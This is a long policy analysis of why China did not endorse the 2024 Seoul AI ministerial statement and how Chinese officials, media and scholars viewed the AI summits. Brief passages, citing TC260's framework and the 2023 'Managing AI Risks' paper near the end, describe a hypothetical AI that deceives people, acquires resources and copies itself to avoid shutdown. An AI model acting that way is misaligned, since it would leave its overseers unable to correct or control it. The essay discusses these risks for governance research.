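China has accepted human-rights wording too often for that to be why it did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement. The ministers mentioned human rights twice. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations", and they hoped AI would help to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. Neither passage would have placed a new obligation on China. Two months earlier, China had co-sponsored the March resolution, in which the General Assembly emphasised respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.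 Nine months after Seoul, in Paris, it accepted the phrase "human rights based". The wording China accepted on both occasions was stronger than the wording in the Seoul statement.

Opposition to the United States explains China's endorsements least well. China endorsed declarations alongside the United States at Bletchley and New Delhi, and without it in Paris. The opposite claim, that China follows the United States, does little better, because the two countries diverged at Seoul and Paris. According to Concordia AI, China's ambassador to the UN also praised the "positive role" that the United States had played in the July resolution, which would be odd for a government that opposed the Americans on principle. EU governments had approved the Paris statement by 6 February, and if Beijing cleared it on a similar timetable, it decided before the American refusal became public.

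Relations with the host are a poor explanation, most clearly in the case of Britain, which hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul under the same prime minister. China endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one, though its relations with London had hardly changed in the six months between them. South Korea's government was close to Washington, so the table counts Seoul as a correct prediction, but the case is marginal. Premier Li Qiang flew to Seoul four days after the ministers' session for the first leaders' meeting between China, Japan and South Korea since 2019, which gave Beijing a reason not to offend its hosts. Good relations probably do affect whom Beijing sends, as in Paris, but that is a separate decision from whether to endorse.

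Solidarity with developing countries does not explain why China did not endorse the Seoul statement, since many of those countries, including India, did. It fits China's decisions in the other five cases, but so would a rule that China endorses everything. Developing countries also may not regard China as one of their own in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers to shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies did not keep most of the benefits.

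The explanation that China endorses declarations because they are vague and widely supported is harder to assess, since it combines two conditions. Wide support cannot have made the difference, because 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and 27 the Seoul statement. If "vague" means that a text creates no legal duty, the Seoul statement was as vague as the others and China should have endorsed it. If it means that a text avoids specifics, the explanation fits Seoul, but only because of the statement's passages on thresholds, which makes it the same as the content explanation. Vagueness and wide support are still a good account of why China endorses declarations so readily, but they don't explain what made the Seoul statement harder to endorse.

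### Why one refusal is not enough

The explanations based on content and standing each fit all six cases. This is weak evidence for either, because any feature unique to the Seoul text would fit equally well. For example, Seoul was the only summit with two host governments and the only one held in May, though presumably neither fact deterred China. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which their predictions differ.

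| | China had the same seat as other governments | A group of leaders met without China |
|---|---|---|
| No shared thresholds for severe risk | Paris, New Delhi, both UN resolutions: China joined | Bletchley Declaration: China endorsed |
| Shared thresholds for severe risk | No case so far | Seoul Ministerial Statement: China did not endorse |

Concern for its standing could explain why China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. The British hosts kept China out of Sunak's smaller meeting on the second day at Bletchley, but governments had already settled the declaration by then. In Seoul the leaders met first, and the ministers stated in their preamble that they were "building upon" the priorities discussed on day one and now sought "actionable items to implement them". By endorsing that statement, China would have agreed to carry out priorities that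 others had discussed without it. The priorities were only safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the substance was harmless, but a government that cares about its rank might still have disliked the arrangement.

Another Bletchley document is weak evidence against the idea that standing explains China's endorsements. On the second day, China joined the agreement to support Yoshua Bengio's scientific report even though it was left out of Sunak's group. However, Chinese officials apparently attended a ministers' meeting that day, so they may have felt sufficiently included.

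Better evidence for the content explanation comes from inside China. The AI Industry Alliance's commitments of December 2024 kept much of the Seoul company pledge but played down its thresholds. A slight to China's standing cannot explain that, because no foreign government took part in the drafting. The alliance, which is guided by the industry ministry, was free to write whatever it liked and still avoided the passage that set the Seoul statement apart.

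The summits on military AI are a separate series on a different subject, but they come closest to filling the empty cell in the table. China endorsed a short, general "call to action" at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but declined the more specific "blueprint for action", even though no inner group of leaders had met without it. Participants in Seoul agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). This favours the explanation based on content, since China accepted the vague text and declined the specific one.

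But two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Beijing therefore accepted the blueprint's most striking principle after negotiating it directly with Washington. It may have disliked something else in the blueprint, which also covered compliance with international law and the assessment of risks. Still, the two decisions suggest that content and standing both matter, and that Beijing cares more about who wrote a limit when the limit is specific. China will endorse a general statement drafted in London or Paris because it commits China to little, but it may want to help write anything that could later restrict its companies or its army.

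In the case of the AI summits, much of the testing would fall to the AI safety institutes and their planned network, but China had no such institute and had not been invited to join the network. By this combined explanation, Beijing could reasonably have expected British and American testers to do most of the technical work and then present the results as an international standard that China had endorsed in advance.

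The objection to this account is that staying out made the problem worse. The statement invited its endorsers to help develop the proposals, so China would have had more influence over the thresholds if it had endorsed. This is the same argument Garfinkel and Heim made for inviting China to Bletchley, applied to China's own decision. But Chinese officials may have doubted that endorsing would give them real influence.

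A lack of time to clear the text may also explain why China did not endorse it at the summit, but not why it does not seem to have joined in the more than two years since. On 20 May 2024, the day before the leaders met, a Korean official told reporters that participating countries were still negotiating the wording of the summit declaration, according to The Asia Business Daily. If the ministers' text was equally late, Chinese diplomats may have had only a few days to consult several ministries about an unfamiliar idea. China could still have joined afterwards, as New Zealand did with Bletchley and Colombia with New Delhi.

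### What Beijing might dislike about thresholds

One possible reason a threshold would trouble China, as the content explanation assumes, is its effect on open models. A company that publishes its weights cannot count on safeguards to keep a model below a threshold, because users can remove the safeguards. Chinese developers publish more of their models than the leading American developers do, so a shared threshold could restrict China's industry more. Wu Zhaohui had defended open release at Bletchley, but no Chinese official has made this argument about Seoul.

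Thresholds would also have restrained the United States first, because the most capable models in 2024 were American. Bill Drexel told Henshall that Beijing might favour strict rules once it despaired of catching up. If he was right, China's reluctance in Seoul would suggest that its leaders still expected to catch up, which they largely did. But China's absence from the list of signatories is weak evidence of what its leaders expected.

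A more technical reason is that nobody could yet measure the risks in question. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more empirical data on some of them. If testers can't reliably tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an agreed threshold might be meaningless, or the country with the best testers might get to define it.

### Chinese documents on loss of control

If China objected to the Seoul statement's content, it was probably not to the list of risks, since Chinese bodies have published much the same list themselves. The most important example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released on 9 September 2024, less than four months after Seoul. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reproduced TC260's English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The introduction to that text presents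 the framework as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies and international organisations.

The framework covers misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how governments might handle AI disasters, says it identifies two routes to catastrophe. In one, AI gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. In the other, a model evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself. These closely match the two examples of severe risk in the Seoul statement. TC260 also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, and for developers to track safety incidents and share information about them.

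As Concordia AI noted, TC260 had already referred to deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks as "long-term risks" in a technical document of February 2024. The reference predates the Seoul statement by three months, though it was brief and the document was mainly about discrimination, commercial violations and content that offends official values. It is some evidence that Beijing held this view before Seoul. If Beijing had come round to it only afterwards, the framework would be of little use in explaining the decision in May.

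*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) provides more evidence from just before the summit. The researchers collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024, from regulations to company white papers, and coded them line by line in the original languages for the risks and remedies they covered. The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so their findings do not depend on what China did in Seoul. The overlap makes it hard to believe that Chinese officials found the subject itself unfamiliar.

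China can warn about loss of control at home and decline to negotiate thresholds abroad without contradicting itself. The framework recognises the risk but is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Beijing can change the framework whenever it likes without asking another government, whereas a threshold agreed with 27 other countries would be much more awkward to revise.

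That position has become harder to maintain as the framework has developed. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, which classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Grading risks requires setting boundaries between grades, and such a boundary is a sort of threshold. The new version also recommends creating an AI safety assessment system. The Carnegie Endowment thought this especially notable, but cautioned that the science of measuring AI risks was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

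Version 2.0 also added a governance principle about preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. China Daily quoted him as saying that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He also listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework was meant to protect. The regulator probably would not have published this if it found the idea embarrassing.

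People close to the state disagree about how urgent the risks are. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the report). An official who shared that opinion could accept every sentence about risk in the Seoul statement and still think it too early to negotiate thresholds.

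By 2026 the warnings came from more senior figures and the technical plans were more practical. A new Chinese standards group held its first meeting on 31 March, with vice-chairs from several state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, Xi spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". TC260 had published version 3.0 of the framework by late September, shortly before Xi met Trump. None of this commits China to shared thresholds, but mutual recognition of tests would require countries to agree on what they are testing for, which is a large part of what the Seoul ministers had in mind.

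The Chinese documents therefore weaken the version of the content explanation in which Beijing did not want to discuss catastrophic risk at all. It may still have objected to other governments helping to decide how much risk was too much. The documents also give some support to the standing explanation, since TC260 asked for guidelines based on consensus and Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework". An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run event, has gone further and proposed that the United Nations oversee frontier risks, with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency responses. That proposal is more ambitious in substance than the Seoul statement, and the obvious difference is that it would work through the United Nations, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

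### Who knows, and what they have said

Chinese officials have said little about the Seoul decision but have been more willing to explain endorsements. After the Paris summit, China's ambassador in South Korea, Dai Bing, described his country as an "active advocate and practitioner of global AI governance". Lokmat Times quoted his post on X, in which he said China wanted an "open, inclusive, beneficial and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". Chinese diplomats often use "non-discriminatory" when they have export controls in mind. Dai speaks for the government, so his statements are direct evidence of how Beijing wanted to present its endorsement. They are weaker evidence of why it decided to endorse, because ambassadors do not usually make unflattering reasons public.

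The hosts of the Seoul summit have not disclosed what China said in the negotiations. Before the summit, a Korean presidential official told reporters to expect noticeable progress in defining "what the risks are and how we can assess them". The Korea Times explained that governments had not identified the risks in detail at Bletchley because discussions were at an early stage and countries saw the matter differently. This fits the content explanation, but the official did not say which countries had differed.

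Brian Tse of Concordia AI was in the room with the Chinese delegation and argued for red lines, but his published remarks don't discuss the government's reasons. Scott Singer, who has closely studied how Chinese companies and ministries handle safety pledges, suggested that red lines looked too restrictive to a government courting its technology firms. This is probably the best-informed guess available, though he was discussing the companies' commitments, not the ministers' text.

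Most other analysts have drawn their conclusions from the list of signatories. Trivium China saw reluctance, and Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that China's absence "suggests some limitations" to the consensus reached at Bletchley. Both readings are sensible, but neither is evidence for the content explanation, because the absence is what needs explaining. The same problem arises with the military summit, where the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) attributed China's refusal to "strategic reasons", a phrase too vague to explain much. India and Israel also attended that summit and did not sign, so China's reasons may not have been specific to China.

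Collections of encouraging quotations also call for some caution. Xi's remarks of July 2026 appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose its examples to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo is unlikely to include counter-examples. Xi's remarks are still informative because he chose to make them in public.

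### What would settle the question

The drafts of the Seoul Ministerial Statement would help most in explaining why China refused to endorse it. If Chinese negotiators tried to delete or soften the passage on thresholds, the refusal was probably about content. If they asked for a place in the leaders' session, or objected to the phrase about building on day one, China's standing at the summit would be a more plausible reason. If they sent no comments at all, the possibility that the delegation lacked clearance to endorse the statement would deserve another look. Britain and South Korea must have these drafts. The EU probably has some too, since it endorsed the statement, and its Council has already released drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts. The EU may be the better place to ask, because British officials can refuse to publish documents that might damage relations with another country.

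A future summit could fill the empty cell in the table. The Swiss hosts could, for example, put shared thresholds into the 2027 Geneva declaration and give China the same part in the drafting as everyone else. China would then decline to endorse the declaration if the content explanation is right, and endorse it if the standing explanation is right. The talks that Xi and Trump agreed to hold in September 2026 offer a similar, smaller test. To run a channel for reporting AI incidents, the two governments will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, which is a modest kind of threshold.

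Chinese thinking has changed since 2024, however. If China endorsed thresholds in Geneva, it might be because TC260 had spent three years learning to grade risks, rather than because Chinese officials were finally treated as equals. A refusal would be more informative, since it would show that equal treatment was not enough. It is hard to establish what Beijing was thinking in May 2024 without the drafts.

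## How Chinese officials, state media and scholars read the summits

Beijing has not explained its decision at Seoul, but Chinese officials, journalists and academics have written a good deal about the summits as a whole. Much of it is in English and aimed at foreigners. Its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and for whom.

### Officials, newspapers and professors

Ministries publish short accounts, known as readouts, of what their officials said and did at a summit. These are the best evidence of how the government wants others to see its participation, and readers can check them against the summit's own documents. Readouts contain little about how officials reached a decision.

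The Communist Party or the state controls Xinhua, the People's Daily, China Daily, CGTN and the Global Times. Their journalists can be blunter than a ministry spokesperson, and they choose which experts to quote. The same opinion in several outlets may come from one person. In December 2025, Zhu Rongsheng of the AI Insight Think Tank told the Global Times that India had invited both China and the United States to raise its stature and become a neutral, key player in global AI governance. ThePrint later surveyed Chinese commentary and attributed the same idea, in nearly the same words, to Lai Jiaqi, a reporter for the news site Guancha, who was probably repeating Zhu.

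Scholars have more freedom, but some work closely with the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council, and Fu Ying used to be a vice-minister of foreign affairs. Fudan University's Institute of International Studies describes itself on its website as a key partner in the foreign ministry's policy research for 2025 to 2027. Scholars' remarks are more informative when they depart from the official position than when they repeat it, especially in a Chinese newspaper, where an editor had to agree to print them.

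### Bletchley and the country "too big to ignore"

After the Bletchley summit, Chinese officials mostly used it to promote Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, presented the initiative to British readers in The Times on 11 November 2023, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023).

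The state newspaper Global Times made a bolder claim in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), calling China "too big to ignore" in global cooperation on AI. It cited an estimate by the brokerage CLSA that Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for American companies. The estimate counted models regardless of quality, and ChatGPT was still ahead of its Chinese competitors. But the British government had used much the same argument to justify inviting China.

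Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told the paper that people would one day look back on the Bletchley Declaration as the origin of AI governance. He thought China's involvement mattered because it could speak for the Global South and offered an alternative to Western regulation. He said the EU imposes rules in advance, while China lets companies put AI on the market and regulates when it needs to.

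That was a questionable description of Chinese policy even then. Since August 2023, China had required companies to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. Li's point is more accurate if he meant that China writes rules for one kind of AI at a time, as each appears, whereas the EU was preparing a single law for all of them.

The same article was much more critical of the second day. Qin An, who works on cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, accused the "like-minded countries" of following the United States in forming a "small circle" against China. The newspaper described British concerns about espionage as unfounded excuses and complained that Western governments wanted China to cooperate in some areas while trying to suppress it in others.

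Qin's complaint has some basis, since Sunak's group met without China. But he made it before China's science ministry disclosed that Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day.

Chinese readers got a fairly direct account of the declaration's warnings. *首个全球性AI声明*, published on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, reported that 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. It also said that Britain and the United States had different priorities for regulation and that researchers were arguing fiercely with one another.

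About a week later, the Global Times published a longer article in Chinese, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("The first AI summit has closed. Can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?"). In it, Cui and Chen (2023) interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had been at Bletchley. Zeng thought the summit could have been better. He had told a roundtable there that the next one would be more complete if the hosts invited 40 countries or more, and he said that inclusive cooperation required the courage to listen to more voices. He accepted that Bletchley was not a purely Western meeting but thought the United Nations was the most suitable place to govern AI worldwide.

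Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Cui and Chen that efforts to govern the misuse of AI were still at the stage of issuing initiatives. He wanted binding rules that all parties accepted. The problems he considered urgent included opaque algorithms, Western governments' control or "capture" of AI platforms, and the division of the profits. The Bletchley Declaration mentions transparency but not the other two.

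### Seoul as a choice

*Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article in China Daily's global edition, comes closest to a Chinese defence of staying outside the Seoul agreements. Li Xuan and Li Xing, who teach at universities in Zhejiang and Guangdong, argued that China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes did not mean it was indifferent to AI safety. In their view, China wanted to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms" while the rules for a new technology were still taking shape.

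As evidence, they cited the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which took up AI governance and declared its support for the United Nations as the main forum, and China's General Assembly resolution on capacity building, which over 140 countries had backed. These examples show that Beijing had other places to work on AI, but not that it turned the network down. Leaders announced the network at a session to which China was not invited.

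In the article, Li and Li say that China kept its distance on purpose, but in the title and conclusion they demand that others stop leaving China out. These positions are compatible if Beijing would join a network whose rules it had helped to write. Li and Li come close to saying this when they describe China as becoming one of the world's rule-makers after years of following other countries' rules. That is similar to the idea that China's standing explains its refusal at Seoul. But they were not officials and did not discuss the ministers' statement, and China Daily noted that the views were their own.

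Other Chinese experts took the network more seriously than a policy of keeping away from it would suggest. The same month, researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a preview of the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. They expected the meeting's agenda and consensus to move global AI governance in a new direction. The preview was part of a series that, according to its editors, tracked foreign research on AI and international security for Chinese readers.

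Later Chinese accounts tend to pass over China's decision not to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement. At Paris, Fu Ying's list of the steps China had taken internationally on the future risks of AI included Xi's initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the July 2024 UN resolution, but not Seoul. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an event China runs, listed the Seoul statement among the summits' achievements in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), without mentioning that China had not endorsed it.

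### Paris and the American refusal

Paris was much easier to present as a success. On 12 February 2025, the day after the summit, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, to share more about it. His answer is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). He said that China's signature showed its "positive attitude" towards developing and governing AI. He also made three claims about how others had received China:

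- Participants had praised China's progress in AI and its principles for governing it.
- The summit had spoken highly of China's work on the UN capacity-building resolution.
- The summit's statement had mentioned the 2025 World AI Conference as a milestone.

The claim about the World AI Conference is correct, although the Paris Statement lists it with three other events. The claim about the resolution is doubtful. The statement acknowledges the General Assembly's resolutions on AI only as a group, along with the work of bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the G7, and it does not praise China. Guo may have meant that speakers at the summit praised the resolution, but he did not name them. He also did not name anyone who offered the general praise of China's progress.

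A reporter from AFP, the French news agency, then asked about Vance's remarks on authoritarian governments and about the American refusal to sign. Guo repeated the ministry's complaints about national security and trade, and said that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference". He did not mention the United States or its refusal.

State media dwelt on the American refusal that Guo had avoided. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), a China Daily article, opens by reporting that, according to analysts, America's absence from the pledge had given Xi's initiative "greater relevance". The article quotes two analysts. Yasir Habib Khan, of a research institute in Pakistan, discussed what China offers developing countries, and Andy Mok, of a Beijing think tank, discussed DeepSeek. Neither quotation mentions the American refusal or Xi's initiative, so the main claim seems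 to be largely the newspaper's own.

Cao also left out Britain, which founded the summit series and had refused to sign too. The omission makes a tidier story, with the United States alone against everyone else. Some other state outlets named both countries. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025) did so in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, as did *薛澜:我们掌握 AI 发展方向,全球治理至关重要*, ap Dafydd's report from Paris for CGTN. The CGTN headline gives Xue Lan's view that people control the direction in which AI develops and that global governance is essential.

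Cao said Zhang Guoqing's trip was widely seen as putting Xi's initiative into practice. The Paris Statement does not name the initiative, and France had its own reasons for wanting a text about access and the public interest. The two documents overlap on help for developing countries, which gave Chinese journalists a real basis for linking them. But the statement would probably have been much the same without Xi's initiative.

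*Cooperation vital to keep the genie in the bottle* (2025), a China Daily editorial published during the summit, said that the risks of AI and legitimate concerns about it had brought everyone to Paris. That description fits Bletchley better than Paris, and the summaries of Zhang's speech contain little like it. The newspaper evidently did not have orders to write only about development.

Fu Ying gave the most developed Chinese argument of the week on 10 February, on a panel with Yoshua Bengio at a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. In CISS's bilingual record, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she divided Chinese concerns about AI safety into risks from using AI today and risks from its future development, and added geopolitics as a third level of concern. She said that technology was improving exponentially while relations between China and the United States were getting worse,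 so the major countries were closing off cooperation just when people needed it most. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019 that people could probably control the machines if the two countries worked together, but that the machines were more likely to win if the countries used advanced AI against each other.

Fu treats American restrictions on China as a safety problem in themselves. She has a point, because rivals who fear falling behind have less time for testing. Her argument also suits Beijing, since the remedy would begin with a change in American policy. American officials would answer that chip controls make the world safer by slowing a rival they do not trust, and Fu did not address that argument in the published record.

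Fu and Bengio also disagreed about open models. She said Chinese academics and companies thought openness made flaws easier to find and fix, and that she worried more about large companies whose models were completely opaque. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse open models, though he agreed that openness helps people find problems.

### New Delhi as India's bid for position

Chinese officials said very little about the New Delhi summit. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks from February 15 to 23, 2026* (2026) covers Ukraine, Iranian oil, Japanese politics and South Korean fines for Chinese fishing boats, but not the summit. Nobody seems to have asked about it, whereas after the Paris summit a state broadcaster had asked the ministry about that one. The ministry was also publishing its answers in batches over the Lunar New Year holiday.

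The science ministry's account, republished in English by I-AIIG, is mostly about Chen Jiachang's speech. It also reports that he met representatives of other governments and international organisations to discuss AI governance and scientific cooperation, and that foreign ministry officials attended. It does not mention the New Delhi Declaration, although China had endorsed it a week earlier. After the Paris summit, Guo had presented China's signature as evidence of its good intentions. The New Delhi endorsement was less useful for that purpose because the United States had also endorsed the declaration.

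Journalists and academics wrote mainly about India. Lin Minwang, a South Asia specialist at Fudan University, told the Global Times that people generally place India in the second or third tier of AI powers. He said it had many entry-level engineers, large datasets and good relations with most countries, and thought its wide range of uses for AI offered room for cooperation with China. Zhu Rongsheng said India was badly short of computing power, partly because of American export restrictions, and that this was the main reason it had to look for partners abroad.

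Chen Xiaoyang, a correspondent for the party newspaper Guangming Daily, made a similar assessment in an article summarised by ThePrint. Chen wrote that India had become a major destination for AI investment by the end of 2025 but lacked chips, energy, water and senior researchers, many of whom worked abroad or for multinational companies. Anonymous writers on the blogging platform Baijiahao were blunter. One called the summit a "giant tech carnival", and another thought that even a distinctively Indian approach to governing AI would not make India the equal of China or the United States. According to IAPS, Chinese commentators also enjoyed a scandal at the summit in which an Indian university presented a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as its own.

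Sana Hashmi, who compiled the survey for ThePrint, concluded that Chinese commentators saw the summit as positioning rather than a breakthrough. She works for a foundation in Taiwan, and her sample mixes newspapers with social media, where the most strident posts get the most attention. But IAPS also concluded, independently, that Chinese media considered the summit significant but hardly a challenge to China.

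According to Hashmi, some writers welcomed the summit as a sign that Western countries would not write the rules for AI alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan devoted a podcast to the summit, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026). They discussed India's idea of a "third way" and how to stop sovereign AI, meaning a country's control over its own AI systems, from turning into protectionism. That question matters to Chinese companies because a government that insists on domestic AI may not buy or adopt theirs.

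### Who played down safety

Jiang also belongs to the Fudan team that released the study *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026) at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The team argues that Western countries have gradually given AI safety less prominence in their international agendas. Their main examples are the Paris and New Delhi summits, which moved from safety towards development, innovation and investment. They add that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and that a G7 statement of June 2025 put less emphasis on security.

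The summit texts support their account of the shift itself, from Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm to a New Delhi Declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

The study is less fair about who was responsible. India, a non-Western country, hosted one of the two summits it uses as its main examples. China endorsed both declarations, and at Bletchley its delegation had asked for development to receive as much weight as safety. When governments at Seoul put forward a plan for severe risks, the main Western countries endorsed it but China did not. The published summaries of Zhang's and Chen's remarks in Paris and New Delhi do not show either man asking for stronger wording on catastrophic risk.

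The Fudan team also welcome much of the change they attribute to the West. They say AI governance is entering a period of "equal emphasis on development and security", in which governments ask how to make AI affordable as well as how to prevent harm. They want clear red lines on security as well. Their position is consistent if they think the early summits neglected development and the later ones neglected safety, but it implies that Beijing is partly to blame, which they do not mention.

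The study also discusses the summits under the policies of Western countries rather than in its section on international organisations, which covers the United Nations, the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. This suggests low expectations for the series, and a view that the meetings reflect what their hosts want and have little independent role.

### A club, or a substitute for the United Nations

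Most Chinese criticism of the summits builds on a line in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published two weeks before the first summit. The initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI. Critics complain that rich countries meet among themselves, and suspect that the rules they make are meant to keep latecomers behind.

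The complaint about membership was strongest in 2023 and 2024, when the hosts invited about 30 countries and a smaller group met without China. Zeng's request for 40 countries went unanswered at Seoul, where Britain and South Korea reused the Bletchley list. Paris and New Delhi then drew participants from more than 100 countries. That makes the series hard to call a rich countries' club, but the host still chooses the guests, and the network of testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit has only ten members.

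The suspicion about motive is harder to test. A July 2026 report on BRICS cooperation by Jiang and colleagues includes a section on escaping developed countries' technological restraints and their monopoly over rules. The World Internet Conference committee accuses some governments of pursuing strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. These restrictions are real, but they come from American law. No summit declaration limits what a developing country may build, buy or use. The Seoul plan for risk thresholds could eventually have led to limits, though at first they would have applied mainly to American companies.

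Many Chinese writers would rather see the United Nations in charge. In remarks collected by MIRI, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" for AI with all countries under the UN framework. The World Internet Conference report, which Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, argues for a UN-led approach at the greatest length. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, Chinese government think tanks and several foreign universities.

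The committee credits the summits with building consensus, but describes their results as voluntary and global governance as fragmented. It then looks for models in older institutions, which do things that an annual summit with no staff cannot. Nuclear inspectors combine checks with technical help, the UN's climate panel gives governments a shared account of the science, and the World Trade Organization settles disputes under common rules.

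Like the summits the committee describes, General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind governments, which weakens the case for preferring the United Nations. Moving the discussion to New York or Geneva would make it more legitimate by giving every country a seat and taking the guest list away from the host, but it would not by itself make anyone comply. A body able to inspect AI companies would need a treaty that both the United States and China accepted.

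Xue Lan offered a less institutional explanation in Washington on 30 April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited him, Zeng and two researchers from North America to a public meeting at the Capitol on existential risks from AI. Sanders asked whether the world had come together to face the threat. In I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue answers that countries have tried, but not enough and not very effectively. He named the summits, the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and various regional efforts, and called them all fragmented. He gave three reasons:

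1. The risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming.
2. AI changes much faster than governments can change their rules.
3. Geopolitical rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to design safeguards together.

None of these would disappear if the United Nations took over. Xue therefore differs from those who treat the choice of forum as the main problem. He suggested that China and the United States start with safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures, since "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

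Xue and Zeng, along with Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, had also put their names to the 2025 memo on reforming the summits, so they probably saw some value in the series. Zeng could support both the memo and a larger role for the United Nations because the memo's plan gave the wider membership its own track.

The best argument for the summits from a Chinese point of view is that they bring American and Chinese officials together to discuss advanced AI when the two governments are barely talking about it. Xiao Qian, however, did not count them as a substitute for direct talks. In Foreign Policy in September 2026, she wrote that the two leading AI powers had held no formal dialogue on AI for two years. Both had attended the Paris and New Delhi summits in that time. She thought talks could not end the competition but could help the two sides manage shared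 risks and keep it from causing a crisis.

Chinese scholars also disagree about the Global South, which Li Zonghui expected China to represent. In their July 2026 report "The Divided South", Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan sort developing countries by their capacity to govern AI and the norms they prefer. Countries that differ so much are unlikely to want one country to speak for them, and at Seoul many of them endorsed a text that China did not.

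### The scientists who warn of extreme risks

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for much more than any summit has agreed to. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* came out in October 2023, a few days before Bletchley. Its two dozen authors included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gao Qiqi from China, alongside Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

They wanted governments to act before the evidence was complete. They reasoned that companies were racing to build systems that could plan and act on their own, and that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the intended goals. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to avoid being switched off. By the time the danger was obvious, people might no longer be able to correct it.

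Their proposals went well beyond the Bletchley Declaration. Governments would require developers to register powerful models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers. For exceptionally dangerous future models, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if a model showed worrying abilities. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

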